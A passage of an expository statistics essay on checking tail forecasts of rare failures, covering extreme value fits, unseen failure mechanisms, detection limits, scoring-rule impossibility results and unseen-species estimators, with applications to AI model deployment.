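# Checking forecasts of rare failures when the worst ones come from mechanisms absent from the sample

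## How a tail forecast is made and how an unseen failure mechanism breaks it

A tail extrapolation estimates how often rare events occur, or how severe they are, by extending a curve fitted to the most extreme observed cases. The statistician Emil Gumbel promoted the practice among engineers and set it out in a 1958 book. A second version grew out of hydrology around 1970, according to *How long should a block be?* (Belzile and Davison, 2026). Flood engineers and insurers have used tail extrapolation for decades, and AI developers have recently adopted it.

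The fitting sample is the set of observations to which the analyst fits the curve. The extrapolation ratio is the number of cases the forecast covers divided by the number in the fitting sample. For example, if a hydrologist uses records of 50 annual floods to forecast the once-in-1,000-years flood, the ratio is 20.

The procedure assumes that the worst future cases will arise in the same way as the worst cases so far. A failure mechanism is the process that produces a failure, and two failures share a mechanism if the same cause, varied in degree, produces both. For example, river floods from ordinary rain and from heavy rain share a mechanism. A dam bursting upstream is a different mechanism, and a long record of rain-fed floods gives no information about how high the water would then rise. The absent component is the part of the true distribution that comes from a mechanism with no example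 in the fitting sample.

### Why anyone needs to extrapolate

AI systems need tail forecasts because they handle far more requests in use than in testing. Evaluation sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). OpenAI's models had more than one billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to The Korea Times (*OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). If each user sent one request a day, a failure with a one-in-ten-million chance per request would happen about a hundred times daily. A test of 10,000 requests would have roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing it.

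A larger test can still miss rare failures that will occur in deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. An evaluation of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but a deployment that handles ten billion would include about a hundred.

Counting failures cannot distinguish between failure rates that are too low to show up in a test. A run of 10,000 tests is likely to produce zero failures whether the rate is one in 20,000 or one in ten million. Forecasters therefore replace the pass-or-fail result with a risk score, a continuous measure of how close an input brings the system to failure, which is informative even when nothing fails. For a river, the score is the height of the water. For a language model, it can be the elicitation probability, which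 is the probability that one fixed query makes the model produce a specified behaviour. Jones and colleagues extrapolate the highest of these probabilities.

### The curves

The survival function $S(s)$ is the fraction of cases that exceed a score $s$. The extreme quantile $Q(n)$ is the score that one case in $n$ exceeds, so $S(Q(n)) = 1/n$. It is the forecast of the worst score among $n$ cases, although the actual worst score is random and exceeds $Q(n)$ about 63% of the time. A sample of $m$ cases gives direct evidence about $S$ down to fractions of about $1/m$. For smaller fractions, the analyst must extrapolate with a curve, and two families of curves are standard.

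The older family describes block maxima. The analyst cuts the record into equal blocks (years, say), keeps the largest value in each, and fits the generalized extreme value distribution, under which the probability that a block's maximum stays at or below $x$ is

$$F(x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]_+^{-1/\xi}\right\}.$$

Here $\mu$ sets the location, $\sigma$ the scale and $\xi$ the shape, and the subscript plus sign turns a negative bracket into zero. The other family uses every case above a high threshold $u$. The amounts by which cases exceed the threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

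$$\Pr(Y-u > x \mid Y>u) \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)_+^{-1/\xi},$$

which becomes $e^{-x/\sigma}$ when $\xi=0$. The scale $\sigma$ depends on the threshold; the shape $\xi$ is the same in both families.

The shape parameter $\xi$ affects an extrapolation most. If it is negative, the tail is bounded and no excess can pass $-\sigma/\xi$. If it is zero, the tail is exponential, so each equal step up in score divides the remaining fraction by the same factor, and a plot of $\log S$ against the score is a straight line. If it is positive, the tail is heavy and falls off like a power of the score. The differences are large far out in the tail. With $\sigma=1$, one exceedance in a million has an excess above 4.7 at $\xi=-0.2$, 13.8 at $\xi=0$ and 74 at $\xi=0.2$.

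Limit theorems justify these curves. If the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent, identically distributed cases converges to a non-trivial distribution, that distribution must be a generalized extreme value distribution. A parallel theorem covers exceedances. The theorem for maxima extends to stationary time series in which extremes far apart in time are nearly independent. These theorems describe the limit as the block length goes to infinity or the threshold rises to the top of the distribution. Analysts have to stop short of that limit, and they hope the sample is already deep enough in the tail for the limit to describe it well.

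The limiting distribution can be a poor approximation when blocks are too short. In *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, Belzile and Davison (2026) fitted 921 daily maximum wind gusts from the Cheeseboro weather station in California, the highest of them 92 miles per hour. When they treated each day as its own block, the predicted distribution for the 50-year maximum extended far beyond 92. Fits with longer blocks roughly agreed with one another and predicted much lower gusts. However, longer blocks or higher thresholds leave fewer points to fit. Convergence can also be slow even for well-behaved data. Belzile and Davison explain that for normally distributed scores, $\xi$ is zero in theory, but convergence is so gradual that the fitted value is negative in practice.

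### A worked example with two mechanisms

Suppose that in a system's ordinary cases, the fraction scoring above $s$ is $10^{-s}$. One case in ten scores above 1, one in a hundred above 2, and one in 10,000 above 4. The tail is exactly exponential, so a forecaster who fits a straight line on the log plot has chosen the correct curve for these cases.

One case in 100,000, however, comes from a second mechanism. Its scores start at 10 and then fall off at the same rate, so a tenth of these cases score above 11 and a hundredth above 12. The full distribution is a mixture, meaning a distribution made of several components, each with its own share of cases and its own tail. For scores of 10 and above,

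$$S(s) = (1-10^{-5})\,10^{-s} + 10^{-5}\cdot 10^{-(s-10)},$$

and below 10 the second term is simply $10^{-5}$.

A tester draws 10,000 cases. Each has a 0.99999 probability of not involving the second mechanism, so the probability that none of them involves it is $0.99999^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$. When that happens, the ten highest scores typically run from about 3 to a little above 4 and lie close to a straight line. An ideal fit, extended to a fraction of one in ten million, gives a worst score of 7.

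Ten million cases will contain about a hundred from the second mechanism. One in a hundred of those scores above 12, so the true figure is about 12.

| Cases forecast for | Worst score from the line | True one-in-$n$ score |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 4.05 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 million | 6 | 11 |
| 10 million | 7 | 12 |
| 1 billion | 9 | 14 |

On the forecast line, one case in a trillion scores above 12, but the true rate is one in ten million, which is 100,000 times higher. On the log plot, the true survival function falls in a straight line to a score of about 5, stays flat at one in 100,000 until 10, and then falls again at the same slope as before. The highest score in the sample of 10,000 is usually not far above 4, just short of the flat stretch.

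Most of the other 10% of samples contain exactly one case from the second mechanism, with a score of 10 or more, above nine scores between 3 and 4. A least-squares line through those ten points, regressing the log fraction on the score as Jones and colleagues do, forecasts a worst score well above 30. The tester therefore gets either 7 or a forecast that is far too high, and almost never 12. Schwarzer and Niekum describe the same instability when the expected number of rare cases in the sample is around one, because each extra rare case moves the fitted line. The forecast becomes reliable again only when the rare cases in the sample well outnumber the points in the fit, which here requires a sample of several million.

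Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution would not have fixed the forecast. The distribution can fit a curved tail, which a straight line cannot, but the usual sample contains only the common component, and that component is exponential. Schwarzer and Niekum accordingly list a generalized Pareto fit as having no effect on this kind of error when the rare component is missing. The limit theorems still hold, because draws from a mixture are identically distributed, but their limit sets in only beyond a score of 10, where the sample has no data.

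### Which component governs the far end

The second mechanism dominates in this example because its scores start 10 units higher, while its rarity of one in 100,000 ($10^{-5}$) offsets only 5 units. Had its scores started at 3 and fallen off at the same rate, it would have supplied only about a hundredth as many high scores as the common component, and the line would have been nearly right at every depth. A rare mechanism distorts the forecast only if its scores reach higher or fall off more slowly than those of the common component.

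If the rare component falls off more slowly than the common one, its rarity only delays its effect until higher scores. Suppose its share is still one in 100,000, but the fraction of rare cases scoring above $s$ is $s^{-2}$, starting from a score of 1. Half of them score below 1.5, among the ordinary cases, so a tester could draw one without noticing. At a score of 4 they make up less than 1% of the exceedances, and the mixture looks like one smooth exponential tail. Above a score of about 6.6 they make up most of the exceedances. The score exceeded by one case in ten million is 10, but the line gives 7. For one case in a billion, the score is 100, but the line gives 9.

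*Extreme value analysis for mixture models with heavy-tailed impurity* (Panov and Morozova, 2021) works out the general case, in which a light-tailed component is mixed with a rare heavy-tailed one. If the rare share is fixed, the heavy component always determines the distribution of the maximum once the sample is large enough, however small the share. If the share instead shrinks as the sample grows, and the expected number of rare cases (sample size times share) stays bounded, the maximum follows the light component's limiting distribution. If that number grows, the heavy component determines the maximum only when the growth is fast enough for the largest rare score to exceed the largest common one. So a small sample and a large deployment drawn from the same mixture can have maxima that follow different laws.

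A smooth tail is therefore weak evidence of a single mechanism. For example, if every case has an exponential tail but the decay rates vary across cases according to a gamma distribution, the mixture is exactly a generalized Pareto distribution with positive $\xi$, which has no kink. Floods on one river can likewise come from snowmelt in most years and tropical storms in a few.

### Four sources of error

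A forecast that misses may have missed because of sampling noise, a wrong curve for the right mechanism, an absent component, or a change in the distribution of inputs. These call for different remedies, and a single bad forecast does not reveal which of them was at work. Schwarzer and Niekum separate them algebraically for the straight-line method. With inputs drawn from one distribution, the forecast minus the actual worst score is, up to a remainder,

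$$T + C - G,$$

where $T$ is noise, $C$ comes from the curvature of the tail, and $G$ is the amount by which the worst case from an absent component exceeds the worst case from the rest.

Sampling noise depends on which cases happened to be in the sample. In the worked example, the highest of 10,000 common scores falls between 3.5 and 5.3 in nine samples out of ten. The noise also may not average out. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that on an exponential tail, at an extrapolation ratio of 1,000, a line through the top ten scores is too high on average. On the example's scale, the excess is about 1.2, so the average forecast would be about 8.2 instead of the ideal 7. Estimates of $\xi$ are noisy too. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) compared the toxicity scores of one language model's outputs with and without random noise added to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts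 per condition, the two estimates of $\xi$ differed by 0.28, which looked like a real effect. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.

More data from the same source shrinks that kind of error, but it does less to correct a curve of the wrong shape. Suppose the scores are standard normal and an analyst draws a straight line on the log plot through the one-in-1,000 and one-in-10,000 scores, 3.09 and 3.72. The line gives 5.61 for one in ten million, but the true value is 5.20. A straight-line forecast is too high when the tail is lighter than exponential, as it is here, and too low when the tail is heavier. The estimated tail shape can also depend on the scale used for the scores. Zhou's toxicity scores were probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, and for one model the estimate of $\xi$ was 1.2 (an extremely heavy tail) at one threshold and about −1 (a sharply bounded tail) at a higher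 one. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the estimates at that higher threshold were between −0.18 and zero for all four models tested.

Because $G$ is never negative, an absent component can only make the forecast too low. In about 82% of cases in the worked example, doubling the sample from 10,000 to 20,000 only makes the forecast more precise around the wrong value. When the first rare case appears, the forecast jumps from far too low to far too high. It settles near 12 only once the rare cases in the sample well outnumber the points in the fit.

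A change in inputs can produce the same missing cases with no bad luck involved. Suppose the second mechanism responds only to prompts in a language that no tester wrote in. Its share is then one in 100,000 in deployment and zero in testing. The chance that a test of $m$ cases misses it and a deployment of $N$ cases meets it is

$$(1-\epsilon_{\text{test}})^m\,\left[1-(1-\epsilon_{\text{deploy}})^N\right],$$

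with $\epsilon$ for its share on each side. When $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$ is zero the first factor equals 1 for every $m$, so no amount of further testing from that source would help. Schwarzer and Niekum treat the unlucky sample and the changed inputs as two ends of one continuum, which seems right as mathematics, though a tester can cure the first by drawing more cases and the second only by drawing different ones. Jones and colleagues assume identical distributions for evaluation and deployment. They suggest that data from a beta test can partly make up for a mismatch, but such data cannot cover changes in what users ask later on.

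## What theory says can be checked from data alone

Forecasts are easiest to check when test cases and deployed cases come from the same distribution, so that a tester misses a rare mechanism only through bad luck. Even then, there are mathematical limits on what the tester can learn from a sample of a given size, whatever statistical method they use.

### Detecting a rare component

Let $P$ be the distribution of scores without the rare mechanism, and $Q$ the distribution of scores it produces. If the mechanism accounts for a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases, the full distribution is $P' = (1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon Q$. A tester draws $n$ cases and wants to know whether they came from $P$ or $P'$.

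Each draw from $P'$ amounts to two steps. A biased coin picks the rare mechanism with probability $\epsilon$, and the score then comes from $Q$ or $P$ accordingly. With probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$ the coin never picks the rare mechanism, and the sample is then exactly what $n$ draws from $P$ would give. Statisticians measure how far apart two distributions are by their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For samples of size $n$,

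$$\mathrm{TV}(P^n, P'^n) \le 1-(1-\epsilon)^n \le n\epsilon.$$

A test raising an alarm is one such event, so a test that raises a false alarm with probability $\alpha$ when the mechanism is absent raises an alarm with probability at most $\alpha + n\epsilon$ when it is present.

Suppose a mechanism produces one case in a million, and the sample has 10,000 cases. The sample has at most a 1% chance of including a case from the mechanism, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the mechanism at most 6% of the time. If every case from the mechanism causes a failure, a deployment of 100 million cases will have about 100 such failures.

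The bound does not depend on $Q$, so a catastrophic mechanism is no easier to detect than a mild one. Only a larger sample helps. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% detection rate requires a distance of at least 0.90, which takes about 2.3 million cases. That many cases are enough only if the tester can recognise any case the mechanism produces. If the scores of those cases overlap with ordinary ones, the test needs a larger sample.

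The argument uses a standard technique, Le Cam's two-point method, which shows that if two distributions give nearly the same samples, no estimator can be accurate for both. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2021) shows that the limits this method gives are nearly exact for a large class of problems. When the quantity of interest is an average over the distribution and some technical conditions hold, the best achievable squared error is within a factor of about seven of the limit set by the worst pair of distributions.

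The same inequality applies to forecasts. Suppose a method takes 10,000 scores and returns an upper limit on the one-in-ten-million score that is correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution. Suppose also that the one-in-a-million mechanism produces only scores above a billion. The one-in-ten-million score is then above a billion too, so under $P'$ the method must return a limit above a billion at least 95% of the time. Under $P$ it must do so at least 94% of the time, because the probability of any result differs by at most 0.01 between the two kinds of sample. The same argument works for any number in place of a billion, so the method must return infinity at least 94% of the time, even when no rare mechanism exists. Any finite upper limit on a score that rare therefore depends on an assumption about the distribution.

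### How often, and how bad

Data alone can put a limit on how frequent an unseen mechanism is. The largest share $\epsilon$ that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no example in $n$ cases solves $(1-\epsilon)^n = 0.05$, which gives

$$\epsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a failure mechanism never appears in $n$ cases, the 95% upper bound on its frequency is about $3/n$ (the rule of three). With 10,000 cases the bound is 0.0003, which would still allow 30,000 occurrences in a deployment of 100 million cases.

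The rule holds only if the tester would have noticed an example of the mechanism. If only one case in ten from the mechanism looks unusual, the bound weakens tenfold to $30/n$. The rule also applies only to mechanisms that can occur in the test distribution.

The sample maximum gives a similar guarantee. The highest of $n$ scores exceeds the one-in-$N$ score with probability $1-(1-1/N)^n$, which reaches 95% when $N$ is about $n/3$. From 10,000 cases, a tester can therefore state a 95% upper limit on the one-in-3,300 score without assuming anything about the shape of the tail. The extrapolation ratio in this example is one third, and any ratio above 1 needs an assumption.

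The rule of three puts no limit on how severe a failure can be, which matters even to someone who cares only about averages. Suppose ordinary requests to a system cost its operator one cent each in damages, and one request in a million costs a million dollars. The rare requests raise the average from \$0.01 to \$1.01, but a sample of 10,000 requests has only a 1% chance of containing one. Making the rare requests rarer and their damages larger can raise the average to any level while leaving samples of that size almost unchanged.

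The statisticians Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage turned this observation into a theorem in 1956. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) describes their two results. First, if a test of whether the average is zero must keep its false-alarm rate for all distributions, it cannot detect a non-zero average more often than it raises false alarms. Second, any confidence interval that is always finite will, for some distributions, miss the true average with probability arbitrarily close to one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a version in which a method that is valid for every distribution with a finite average cannot return intervals of finite length when outcomes are unbounded.

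*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) obtains valid tests by restricting the possible outcomes only to those that are never negative. With losses, this restriction lets a tester show that the average is at least some amount, because large losses in the sample would be unlikely if the average were small. The tester still can't put an upper limit on the average, because the restriction doesn't rule out the million-dollar request.

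If the loss in any one case is at most $B$, a mechanism with no example in $n$ cases adds at most about $3B/n$ to the average loss, at 95% confidence. Elicitation probabilities cannot exceed 1, so after 10,000 queries an unseen mechanism can raise their average by at most about 0.0003. But the highest elicitation probability in deployment, which Jones and colleagues forecast, can still be anything up to 1.

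### Ranking tail forecasts by their average score

Forecasters in meteorology and finance often compare forecasts by penalizing each one after every outcome and averaging the penalties. The penalty is set by a scoring function if the forecast is a single number, and by a scoring rule if it is a whole distribution. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. A natural way to rank tail extrapolations would be to compare their average penalties on data held out from the fit.

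Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no scoring function can check forecasts of the quantities that describe the far tail. Their proof relies on what happens when two distributions are mixed. The average of the mixture lies between the two averages, but its upper endpoint, the highest possible value, is the larger of the two endpoints, however small the share of the component that has it. Among heavy-tailed distributions, the component with the heavier tail likewise determines the mixture's shape parameter $\xi$.

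No scoring function always gives the correct upper endpoint of a distribution a lower expected penalty than any other forecast. Suppose one did, and mix a distribution with endpoint 10 and another with endpoint 100. A forecast of 10 has the lower expected penalty under the first distribution alone, and a forecast of 100 has the lower one under the second alone. The difference between the two expected penalties changes linearly with the second distribution's share, so the forecasts tie at some share between 0 and 1. But every such mixture has endpoint 100, so the forecast of 100 should have the lower expected penalty at that share too, which contradicts the tie. At shares below the tie, a forecaster who ignores the rare component and forecasts 10 gets the lower expected penalty.

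Some quantities that have no scoring function of their own can still be scored if forecasters report other quantities with them. The variance, for example, can be calculated from the average and the average square, which both have scoring functions. Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, no finite list of additional quantities makes this possible for the endpoint or the shape parameter.

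Asking for the whole distribution does not help either. Suppose the true distribution is $G$ and a forecaster reports $(1-\lambda)G + \lambda F$, where $F$ has a much heavier tail. Under any proper scoring rule with finite expected penalties, the report's expected penalty exceeds the minimum, which is that of $G$, by at most $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ times a number that depends on $F$ and $G$ but not on $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ shrinks toward zero, the report scores almost as well as $G$, but its far tail stays as heavy as $F$'s.

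Two forecasts show how large the discrepancy can be. One is exponential, with a fraction $e^{-x}$ of outcomes above $x$. The other is a mixture of 99.9% the same exponential and 0.1% a heavy-tailed component with a fraction $(1+x)^{-2}$ above $x$. The penalty is the continuous ranked probability score, a widely used proper scoring rule. For each threshold, it takes the forecast probability of an outcome at or below the threshold, subtracts 1 if the actual outcome was at or below it and 0 otherwise, and squares the result. It then integrates these squares over all thresholds.

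| | Exponential forecast | Forecast with 0.1% heavy component |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty if the exponential is true | 0.5 | 0.500000026 |
| Shape parameter $\xi$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| One-in-1,000 score | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| One-in-a-million score | 13.8 | 30.6 |
| One-in-100-million score | 18.4 | 315 |

For this rule, the expected difference in penalty is the integral of the squared gap between the two distribution functions. Its size is therefore 0.000000026 whether the exponential forecast is correct or the heavy component is real. On 10,000 held-out cases, the standard error of the measured difference is about 55 times that size, so the two forecasts are almost equally likely to score better. The expected difference would reach twice the standard error only after about 120 million cases.

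Counting the cases that score above a high threshold takes far less data than comparing averaged penalties, because nearly all the variation in the averaged penalty comes from ordinary cases, on which the two forecasts agree. Among 1.5 million cases, about three will score above 20 if the heavy component is real, and almost certainly none will if it is not.

Statisticians have tried to fix this by giving high thresholds more weight. If only thresholds above 10 count and the exponential is true, the difference rises from about 5 parts in 100 million of the total penalty to about 5 parts in a million, but Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem also covers weighted rules. Under a logarithmic rule, the penalty is minus the log of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome, so a single extreme case can change the score a lot. For an outcome of 300, the penalty would be 300 points for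 the exponential forecast and about 23 for the mixed one. However, outcomes that high occur about once in 90 million cases, and a sample without one won't show this gap.

Ranking tail forecasts by average score therefore mostly measures how well they describe ordinary cases. The order can also depend on the scoring rule. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compared five artificial forecasts under one family of scores. One was exactly right except for a large error in a small region, much like a forecast that misses a rare mechanism. It ranked first, second or fourth depending on how steeply the penalty grew with the size of the error.

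Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users seldom need the shape parameter itself. They usually want a high quantile, such as the one-in-a-million score, and quantiles do have valid scoring functions. Forecasts of that quantile can therefore be evaluated in theory, but in practice checking one takes a sample of millions.

### Counting mechanisms as if they were species

Ecologists who have caught a few thousand butterflies can estimate how likely the next one is to belong to a species they have not yet caught. The same method can estimate how often unseen failure mechanisms will occur, with test cases treated as specimens and mechanisms as species.

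The standard estimate of the probability that a new case has an unseen mechanism is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a tester removes one case at random from a sample of $n$. Its mechanism is missing from the other $n-1$ cases exactly when the removed case was the only example of that mechanism. If $\Phi_1$ is the number of mechanisms with exactly one example, this happens with probability $\Phi_1/n$. The removed case can stand in for a new case drawn after the other $n-1$, so $\Phi_1/n$ is, on average, the probability that a new case has a mechanism not seen in $n-1$ earlier ones.

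For example, a tester runs 10,000 prompts, finds 60 failures and sorts them into 12 mechanisms, 3 of which appear only once. The estimated probability that the next prompt triggers an unseen mechanism is 3/10,000. At that rate, 100 million deployed prompts would produce about 30,000 failures from mechanisms absent from the test.

The estimate works well when the danger is spread over many rare mechanisms. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, each causing one case in a million. A sample of 10,000 cases will contain about ten of these mechanisms, nearly all appearing only once, and the estimate will be about 0.001, which is within about a third of the true value in most samples. If there is only one such mechanism, the estimate is still right on average but wrong in every sample. In 99% of samples it is zero, although the true probability is one in a million. In the other 1% it is one in 10,000,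 although no mechanism remains unseen.

Most of the proven accuracy guarantees for the Good–Turing estimate concern the absolute size of its error. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, report that this error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 cases it is on the order of 0.01, which is too large to be useful when the probability in question is one in a million. Lee and Böhme also used a genetic algorithm to search for better estimators. The ones it found had about 80% of the Good–Turing estimate's mean squared error and beat it in over 96% of runs with at least as many cases as categories. This gain is useful but far too small to reveal a mechanism absent from the sample.

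Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no estimator of the total probability of unseen outcomes can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution. They start with outcomes whose probabilities halve at each step. They then split each outcome after the first into two, one with a quarter of its probability and the other with three quarters, without revealing which is which. Two distributions that differ in one of these splits can produce identical samples, although the unseen probability is 7/5 as large under one as under the other. This happens with a fixed positive probability at arbitrarily large sample sizes, so every estimator keeps failing for some distribution in the family, even if the statistician knows that the distribution belongs to it.

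A second theorem in the same paper extends the result to continuous scores. No method can reliably estimate, to within a small percentage and for all distributions, the probability that the next score will exceed the highest one so far. Estimating even this probability therefore requires an assumption about the distribution. The tails that Mossel and Ohannessian construct contain nothing catastrophic, though, and a factor of 7/5 is small compared with the errors that an absent component can cause.

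Software testers use the species analogy too. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) cites a 2018 proposal by the computer scientist Marcel Böhme to treat software testing as species discovery. It distinguishes two questions this approach can address: how many bugs exist, and how many will turn up in a given period of use.

In software, a species can be any behaviour, harmful or not. Suppose a million random inputs cause no crash, and 40 paths through the program are each taken by exactly one input. The estimated probability that the next input takes a new path is 40 in a million. If a crash can occur only on a new path, it is no more likely than taking a new path, so the tester can estimate an upper limit on the remaining risk from a test with no failures. The estimate still holds only on average, and it has the same weakness when the unseen probability all belongs to a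 single path.

### How many new mechanisms a deployment will reveal

The Good–Turing estimate concerns the next case, but a developer about to release a system would also like to know how many new mechanisms will appear in the next million or billion cases. This question goes back to the naturalist Alexander Corbet. After trapping butterflies in Malaya for two years in the early 1940s, he asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on.

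Good and his colleague George Toulmin gave a simple formula in 1956. Let $t$ be the number of new cases divided by the number in the sample, and $\Phi_i$ the number of species with exactly $i$ examples. The predicted number of new species is

$$\hat U = t\,\Phi_1 - t^2\,\Phi_2 + t^3\,\Phi_3 - \cdots$$

To derive it, suppose a species' counts follow the Poisson distribution, with an expected count of $\mu$ in the first sample. The first sample misses the species with probability $e^{-\mu}$, and the second finds it with probability $1-e^{-t\mu}$. Multiplying these probabilities and expanding the second in powers of $t\mu$ gives the terms $e^{-\mu}\mu^i/i!$, each multiplied by $t^i$ with alternating sign. Since $e^{-\mu}\mu^i/i!$ is the probability that the species appears exactly $i$ times in the first sample, summing it over all species gives the expected value of $\Phi_i$, which the observed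 count estimates.

If the second trip is as long as the first, $t$ is 1. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016) reproduces Corbet's counts for species caught up to 15 times. From these counts, the formula gives $118 - 74 + 44 - \dots + 6 = 75$ new species.

The formula becomes unreliable for longer trips because the powers of $t$ grow so fast. If the second trip is twice as long as the first, the formula predicts 8,388 new species from the same 15 counts, which is absurd for a sample with 435 species in those columns. Without the last count, it predicts minus 188,220.

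Orlitsky and colleagues stabilise the formula by cutting the series off at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs, so that the large terms mostly cancel. They prove that the error, as a fraction of the number of new cases, can then be made small for $t$ up to a multiple of $\log n$, and that no method can do better for all distributions. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9, so a sample of 10,000 cases supports a prediction for something like ten times as many cases, but 100 million deployed cases would be 10,000 times as many. If the constant in front of the logarithm is about 1, a tester would need roughly six million cases to make a prediction for 100 million.

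Eriksson's re-examination does not change the logarithmic limit but improves the methods within it. For $t$ up to 1, Eriksson shows that the Good–Toulmin formula is the only one that satisfies some natural consistency conditions and has a better error rate than always predicting zero. One condition is that predictions from two expeditions to places with no species in common can be added together. Eriksson also gives prediction intervals, which the formula had lacked. For Corbet's 15 counts, the 95% interval runs from about 31 to 119 new species.

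For larger $t$, Eriksson constructs a new estimator by minimising a bound on its worst-case error. In simulations with about 1,000 observations and $t = 5$, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time for most of the distributions tested, but only 78% of the time for 5,000 equally common species. Intervals built the same way around Orlitsky and colleagues' estimator contained it between 0% and 90% of the time, because they don't account for that estimator's bias.

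Eriksson also objects to the assumption that specimens arrive independently. Butterflies of one species cluster together, and a diver reports a whole school of fish at once. In the extreme case, every animal lives in one cave, so an expedition finds all of the species or none, and no estimator can predict the number of new species. Failures can cluster too, for example when one faulty component exposes many weaknesses at once. Eriksson restores the guarantees by assuming a maximum number of species per observation, but the typical error can grow in proportion to that maximum.

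The order of the observations also matters. On messages from a social network, the methods performed very differently when Eriksson shuffled the data than when the messages stayed in their true order, which suggests that the mix of senders was changing over time. A deployed AI system whose users keep finding new uses for it would violate the assumption in the same way.

### Who decides what counts as one mechanism

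Failures, unlike butterflies, have no accepted classification, so people can get different estimates of the unseen probability from the same data. In the test with 60 failures in 10,000 prompts, the tester found 12 mechanisms, 3 of them with a single example. A colleague who treated every failure as its own mechanism would count 60 single examples and estimate the unseen probability at 0.006. Another who attributed all 60 to "insufficient training" would count none and estimate zero.

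Defining a mechanism as one cause that varies in degree helps a tester decide which failures share a mechanism, but it does not settle the question. Suppose a chat model gives dangerous instructions in three languages. These could be three failures of one safety filter or three separate gaps in its training data, and the conversation logs may not show which. The tester then has to find out another way, such as by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the failures go away together.

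These methods also don't measure how severe the failures from unseen mechanisms would be, just as a prediction of 75 new species doesn't show how many are poisonous. The estimated 30,000 failures from unseen mechanisms could all be harmless formatting errors, or one of them could be worse than everything in the test combined. A forecaster can therefore use an estimate of the number of unseen mechanisms to tell that a tail extrapolation is missing something, but not to correct it.

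### What an assumption can buy

The limits so far apply to methods that must work for every distribution. A statistician who assumes more can do better. *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (Favaro and Naulet, 2021) assumes that the number of species with probability above $x$ grows roughly like $x^{-\alpha}$ as $x$ shrinks, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This is a form of regular variation, the assumption that a tail eventually behaves like a power law. Extreme value theory makes the same assumption about scores when $\xi$ is positive.

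Under this assumption, the logarithm of the largest workable ratio grows like $n^{\alpha/2}/\sqrt{\log n}$, so the ratio depends heavily on $\alpha$. With 10,000 cases and the unknown constants set to 1, the ratio is about 500,000 if $\alpha$ is 0.8, about 27 if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and about 3 if $\alpha$ is 0.25.

Eriksson recommends a simple way to make such predictions. It estimates $\alpha$ as the fraction of observed species that have a single example, and the total number of species then grows as the number of cases to the power $\alpha$. For the tester with 12 mechanisms and 3 single examples, $\alpha$ is 0.25. Going from 10,000 cases to 100 million multiplies the number of mechanisms by $10{,}000^{0.25} = 10$, so the formula predicts 108 new ones. If the test had found one more mechanism with a single example, the prediction would have been 208. Neither prediction is very reliable, because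 there is so little data and a 10,000-fold increase in cases is so far beyond the workable range for this $\alpha$.

A distribution can be regularly varying and still have a component that is absent from the sample. The distribution with the 0.1% heavy component satisfies the condition exactly, with $\xi = 0.5$, because the heavy component supplies nearly all of the very high scores. But regular variation guarantees a power law only at high enough scores, which in this example begin just beyond the data, so a sample of 10,000 looks exponential, as with the slowly falling rare component described earlier. At a score of 9.2, which about one case in 10,000 exceeds, the true fraction of higher scores is only about 10% above the exponential value, but at 20 it is 1,100 times the exponential value.

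Forecasting beyond the sample requires a stronger assumption, that the curve fitted to the sample stays accurate from the depth of the sample to the depth of the forecast. Favaro and Naulet make an assumption of this kind. Because regular variation alone is too weak for reliable prediction, they also limit how far the true count of species may stray from the power law at each level of probability. This limit still allows an additional mechanism that dominates beyond the sample, because one more mechanism changes the count by only one, however severe its failures are. A similar limit on a survival function would rule out such a mechanism.

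A condition on the shape of the tail can serve the same purpose. The condition is that on a plot of $\log S$ against the score, the curve never becomes less steep as the score rises. A straight line through two known points on the curve then lies on or above the curve at every higher score, so a straight-line forecast can overestimate $S$ but not underestimate it, apart from sampling noise. This condition excludes both the heavy component here and the detached second mechanism in the earlier worked example, since each makes the curve flatten. It holds for normal and exponential distributions but fails for any power law.

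A sample can contradict such a condition within the range it covers, but it cannot confirm the condition beyond that range. Favaro and Naulet write that data can easily reject their own power law but never establish it with certainty, and they conclude that support for it has to come from biological or physical knowledge of the process that generates the data.

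## Tests that use only the fitting sample

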